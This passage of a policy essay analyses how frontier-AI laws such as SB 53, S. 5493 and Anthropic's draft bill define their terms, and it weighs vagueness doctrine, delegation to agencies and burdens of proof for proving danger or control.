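| Prison for individuals | Few convictions, but cautious people abandon lawful research | Almost all the research that might be covered stops |

California's SB 53 shows how vague wording can weaken a rule. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances" from the ban on misleading the public. A company that declares its model free of "material" catastrophic risk therefore probably doesn't violate the ban if it acted in good faith and its narrow reading of "material" was reasonable,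 even if a judge would have read the word more broadly.

S. 5493 mostly belongs in the bottom left. American legislators could not write the bottom-right law directly, because prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. They could come close to it by requiring developers to prove safety before they get a permit and punishing anyone who proceeds without one. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the defendant needed a permit and had none.

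### The constitutional limit on vague crimes

US courts strike down vague criminal laws partly to give people fair warning and partly to stop police and prosecutors from deciding for themselves what the law forbids.

The Supreme Court's closest precedent for "could lead to" is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegal gun possession by anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. Violent felonies included a few named crimes, such as burglary and arson, and any other crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply that clause, judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. The Court had already tried to explain the clause in four cases, but lower courts still disagreed about it.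 Johnson's disputed conviction was for possessing a sawed-off shotgun, which injures no one unless somebody uses it. The Court struck down the clause as unconstitutionally vague.

"Could lead to" leaves similar questions open, including how likely superintelligence must be and how much further work it may take. But the Court also said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A prosecutor would argue that S. 5493 is such a law because it concerns a real model with abilities experts can test. The defense would reply that nobody has built superintelligence, so a judge would still have to imagine how the model might lead to it. A court could reasonably strike down the general phrase and keep the listed characteristics, some of which are much clearer.

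Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with" illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to study the rules and may be able to ask officials what they mean, and that civil penalties are less severe than criminal ones. It also said that courts should be stricter when a law threatens free speech, which would matter for a ban on publishing AI research.

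This doctrine, like the courts' habit of narrowing broad statutes, helps only against sweeping laws. A company that benefits from a narrow reading won't sue to remove the ambiguity.

### What a developer has to know

A requirement of intent or knowledge can make a vague crime fairer. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police had found an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under the law. The owner said it had never fired that way for him. The crime carried up to 10 years in prison. The law did not mention the owner's state of mind, but the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun.

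A developer could use the same defense if a model turned out to have a banned ability that no test had revealed. But S. 5493 requires only recklessness at minimum, so it would still cover a developer who strongly suspected the model had the ability and went ahead without testing for it.

But these requirements mostly excuse mistakes about facts. A developer can know every test result for a model and still not know whether "could lead to" covers that model. American courts generally do not accept misunderstanding a law as a defense. A drafter could add protection for anyone who reasonably relied on a written ruling from the responsible agency.

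Hernandez wants strict liability, but only with thresholds specific enough for companies to follow. This is sensible because a company can count its own training operations, so a civil fine for failing to report a run above a stated number would be fair even if the failure was an accident. Strict liability for building something that "could lead to" superintelligence would be much worse, because the developer couldn't check beforehand whether the rule applied, and an honest mistake would be no defense.

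Amodei prefers civil liability based on fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports his view that companies should pay for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they complied with AI legislation. "Reasonable care" is also vague, but nobody goes to prison for misjudging it, and a court applies it to something that has already happened.

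### Who can change the definition

Legislators can leave a word vague if somebody else has the power to make it precise later, and they can set a precise number if somebody can update it as the technology changes.

An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology will send them recommendations every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Legislators may ignore these, but if they accepted the first set during the 2027 session, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. At the growth rate that Ansari cites, the largest training runs would quadruple in size over that year.

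The EU gives more power to its executive, the European Commission, which can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, or add other measures, through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. The Code of Practice adds detail about the duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups. Developers that don't sign it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

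Delegation speeds up decisions and leaves them to people who understand the subject. Its best-known danger is capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over their regulator. AI developers know the most about their own models and can afford to send staff to every consultation, so the people who write a code will hear a lot from them. But keeping the decision in a legislature doesn't remove this influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

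Officials may also use a flexible definition against a company they dislike. Hashim thinks Anthropic's October draft reflects this fear, since a "capricious" executive branch had already targeted the company. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for independent evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. It would also block many state laws, so Congress would have to pass another law to strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law overriding the states should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

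Purser's criticism is persuasive, partly because Anthropic expects the right measure to change. The company's June framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also exceed a revenue or spending figure. Anthropic added that a threshold based on abilities may make sense later, as dangerous models take less compute. OpenAI's blueprint from the same month leaves even more undecided. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the blueprint postpones both defining the thresholds and creating the assessors. When a company supports such a plan, neither it nor the public yet knows what it has agreed to.

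Drug law offers a compromise. Underground chemists used to alter banned drugs slightly and sell the new molecules legally while officials went through the slow process of listing them. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily if that was necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general had to give 30 days' notice, and the ban expired after a year, or 18 months with an extension. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991. An AI agency with a similar power could respond quickly to a new training method. The notice would protect researchers better than the draft treaty's immediate emergency changes, although a developer could use the 30 days to finish what it was doing.

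American drafters who want an agency to define a law's terms need to grant that power explicitly. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. If a law uses the word "capable" and does not name anyone to define it, judges will ultimately decide what it means.

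The FRONTIER Act names an official, but a better version would let that official lower the thresholds as well as raise them, with notice and an expiry date. It would also leave the creation of new crimes to Congress.

### When the government has to prove danger

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have "the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic's October draft bill contains such an authority, but the government would find it hard to use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it would cover only a "foreseeable, imminent risk", which the Commerce Department would have to prove in federal court.

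Hashim reports that the department would need to make its own detailed argument, separate from an independent evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. This procedure is unusually demanding, because when companies challenge agencies in court, judges usually accept factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Stanciuc reports that the draft also bars any other agency or official from suspending a model.

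The government would have to prove all this with evidence that mostly belongs to the developer. An evaluator would examine the developer's models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. But the developer could choose and pay the evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators could also certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, expects evaluators to compete by offering the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information inside the developer.

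The burden of proof matters most when tests are poor. For example, assessors might examine 100 new models, 5 of them dangerous, and be able to show that 40 are safe and 2 are dangerous. They could not tell whether each of the other 58 is safe, and those 58 include the remaining 3 dangerous models.

- If the government has to prove danger, it blocks 2 models and 98 go ahead, including 3 dangerous ones.
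- If developers have to prove safety, 40 go ahead and 60 do not, including 55 harmless ones.

If better tests left only 5 models unsettled, the two rules would give different results for only those 5, so people who disagree about the burden of proof should be able to agree to fund better tests.

A judge also has to distinguish the chance of a catastrophe from the strength of the evidence for it. If a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a mass-casualty attack, the government cannot prove that an attack is likely, but it might prove that the 5 percent risk is real. Anthropic's draft helps the government by requiring proof of a risk rather than of a future attack. But "foreseeable" and "imminent" do not specify how large the risk must be, and a company's lawyers would argue that 5 percent is too small.

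Nathan Calvin of Encode concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to block or restrict a frontier model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can for dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said the law should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers and that it was probably time to reconsider the risk threshold.

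Mowshowitz, who quotes the reply, rejects the comparison because accidents at ordinary workplaces are limited, while a mistake about a frontier model may be permanent. Mowshowitz concludes that officials should stop the model first and argue afterward. The government already does this informally, in Mowshowitz's view, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, and a formal order that the company could quickly challenge in court would be an improvement. A formal order would help companies as well as the public, because an informal demand gives companies nothing definite to appeal.

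Cimino's workplace example would support a much stronger power than the one in the draft. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a judge can order an employer to stop a dangerous practice for up to five days without first hearing from the employer. The Act also defines imminence better. A danger is imminent if it "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" immediately, or before ordinary enforcement can remove it.

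Applied to AI, that wording would cover the pathogen model whose attacker needs two years in a laboratory. Once the company publishes the weights, no enforcement process can remove the danger, so the harm would come before any remedy even if it took ten years. A court could therefore act the day before release, even if no attack was close. The same test would be harder to meet for a model that the company runs on its own servers and can switch off, which makes sense because officials would have more time.

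Amodei's position had already changed by November, when Amodei published an essay proposing that the government be able to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. The test would be an "unacceptable risk to the public", and officials would follow a "well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. The risk would no longer have to be imminent, but "unacceptable" is left undefined. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. That is probably right, although a process can at least require officials to publish their reasons and let the company respond.

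### When the developer has to prove control

In September 2026 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested wording that would let developers build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority that they could keep those systems under adequate control. Marcus, who opposes the permanent ban in S. 5493, endorsed the wording. The rule would end the halt for each developer that met the standard, without a vote in Congress.

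*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) had already urged governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. Under the 2026 wording, as under Tegmark's proposal, courts would not have to decide what superintelligence is. They would still have to decide which systems are "capable" enough to need permission, and the authority would have to decide what counts as "high assurance" of control.

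The word "capable" has much the same role here that "superintelligence" has in S. 5493, and it raises the same questions about which tasks to count and whom to compare the system with. It also determines who has to stop and apply for permission. If it stays vague and building without permission is a crime, the graduate student is no better off than under the "could lead to" wording. The law would need a precise line, such as an amount of training compute or a score on named tests, and that line would have the weaknesses that earlier sections describe. But an error would do less harm than under a ban, because a developer above the line could still apply.

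"High assurance" can safely stay less precise, because the authority applies it before anyone builds the system. A developer who misjudges the standard is refused and can return with better evidence, whereas one who misjudges a criminal ban may go to prison. The wording therefore moves part of the problem of definition to a stage where developers can correct their mistakes.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires nuclear reactors to provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety, a phrase that Congress never defined. Regulators gradually specified what it required in detailed technical rules. In 1986, 32 years after the Act, they added a numerical goal that a reactor should increase a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death by no more than 0.1 percent. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the goal allows a reactor to add a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million.

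Reactor engineers could estimate such numbers from records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records of how often developers lose control of systems more powerful than today's, so an AI authority would have to rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. Lifland's group thinks safety cases are the wrong basis for slowing AI at present and prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. Officials can count computing operations, but they would have trouble judging a long argument about the goals of a system that does not exist yet.

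The level of confidence required would matter a great deal. If an authority required 99 percent confidence and its estimates were accurate, about one in every hundred systems it approved would be one its developer could not control. That is plainly too low a standard for a system that might end human control. But if the authority required 99.9999 percent, probably no developer could satisfy it with current methods, and the temporary halt would last indefinitely. Some of Aguirre's supporters would welcome that. Those who support the wording because it allows the halt to end should ask what evidence would satisfy the authority, and whether developers could gather it without first building the system.
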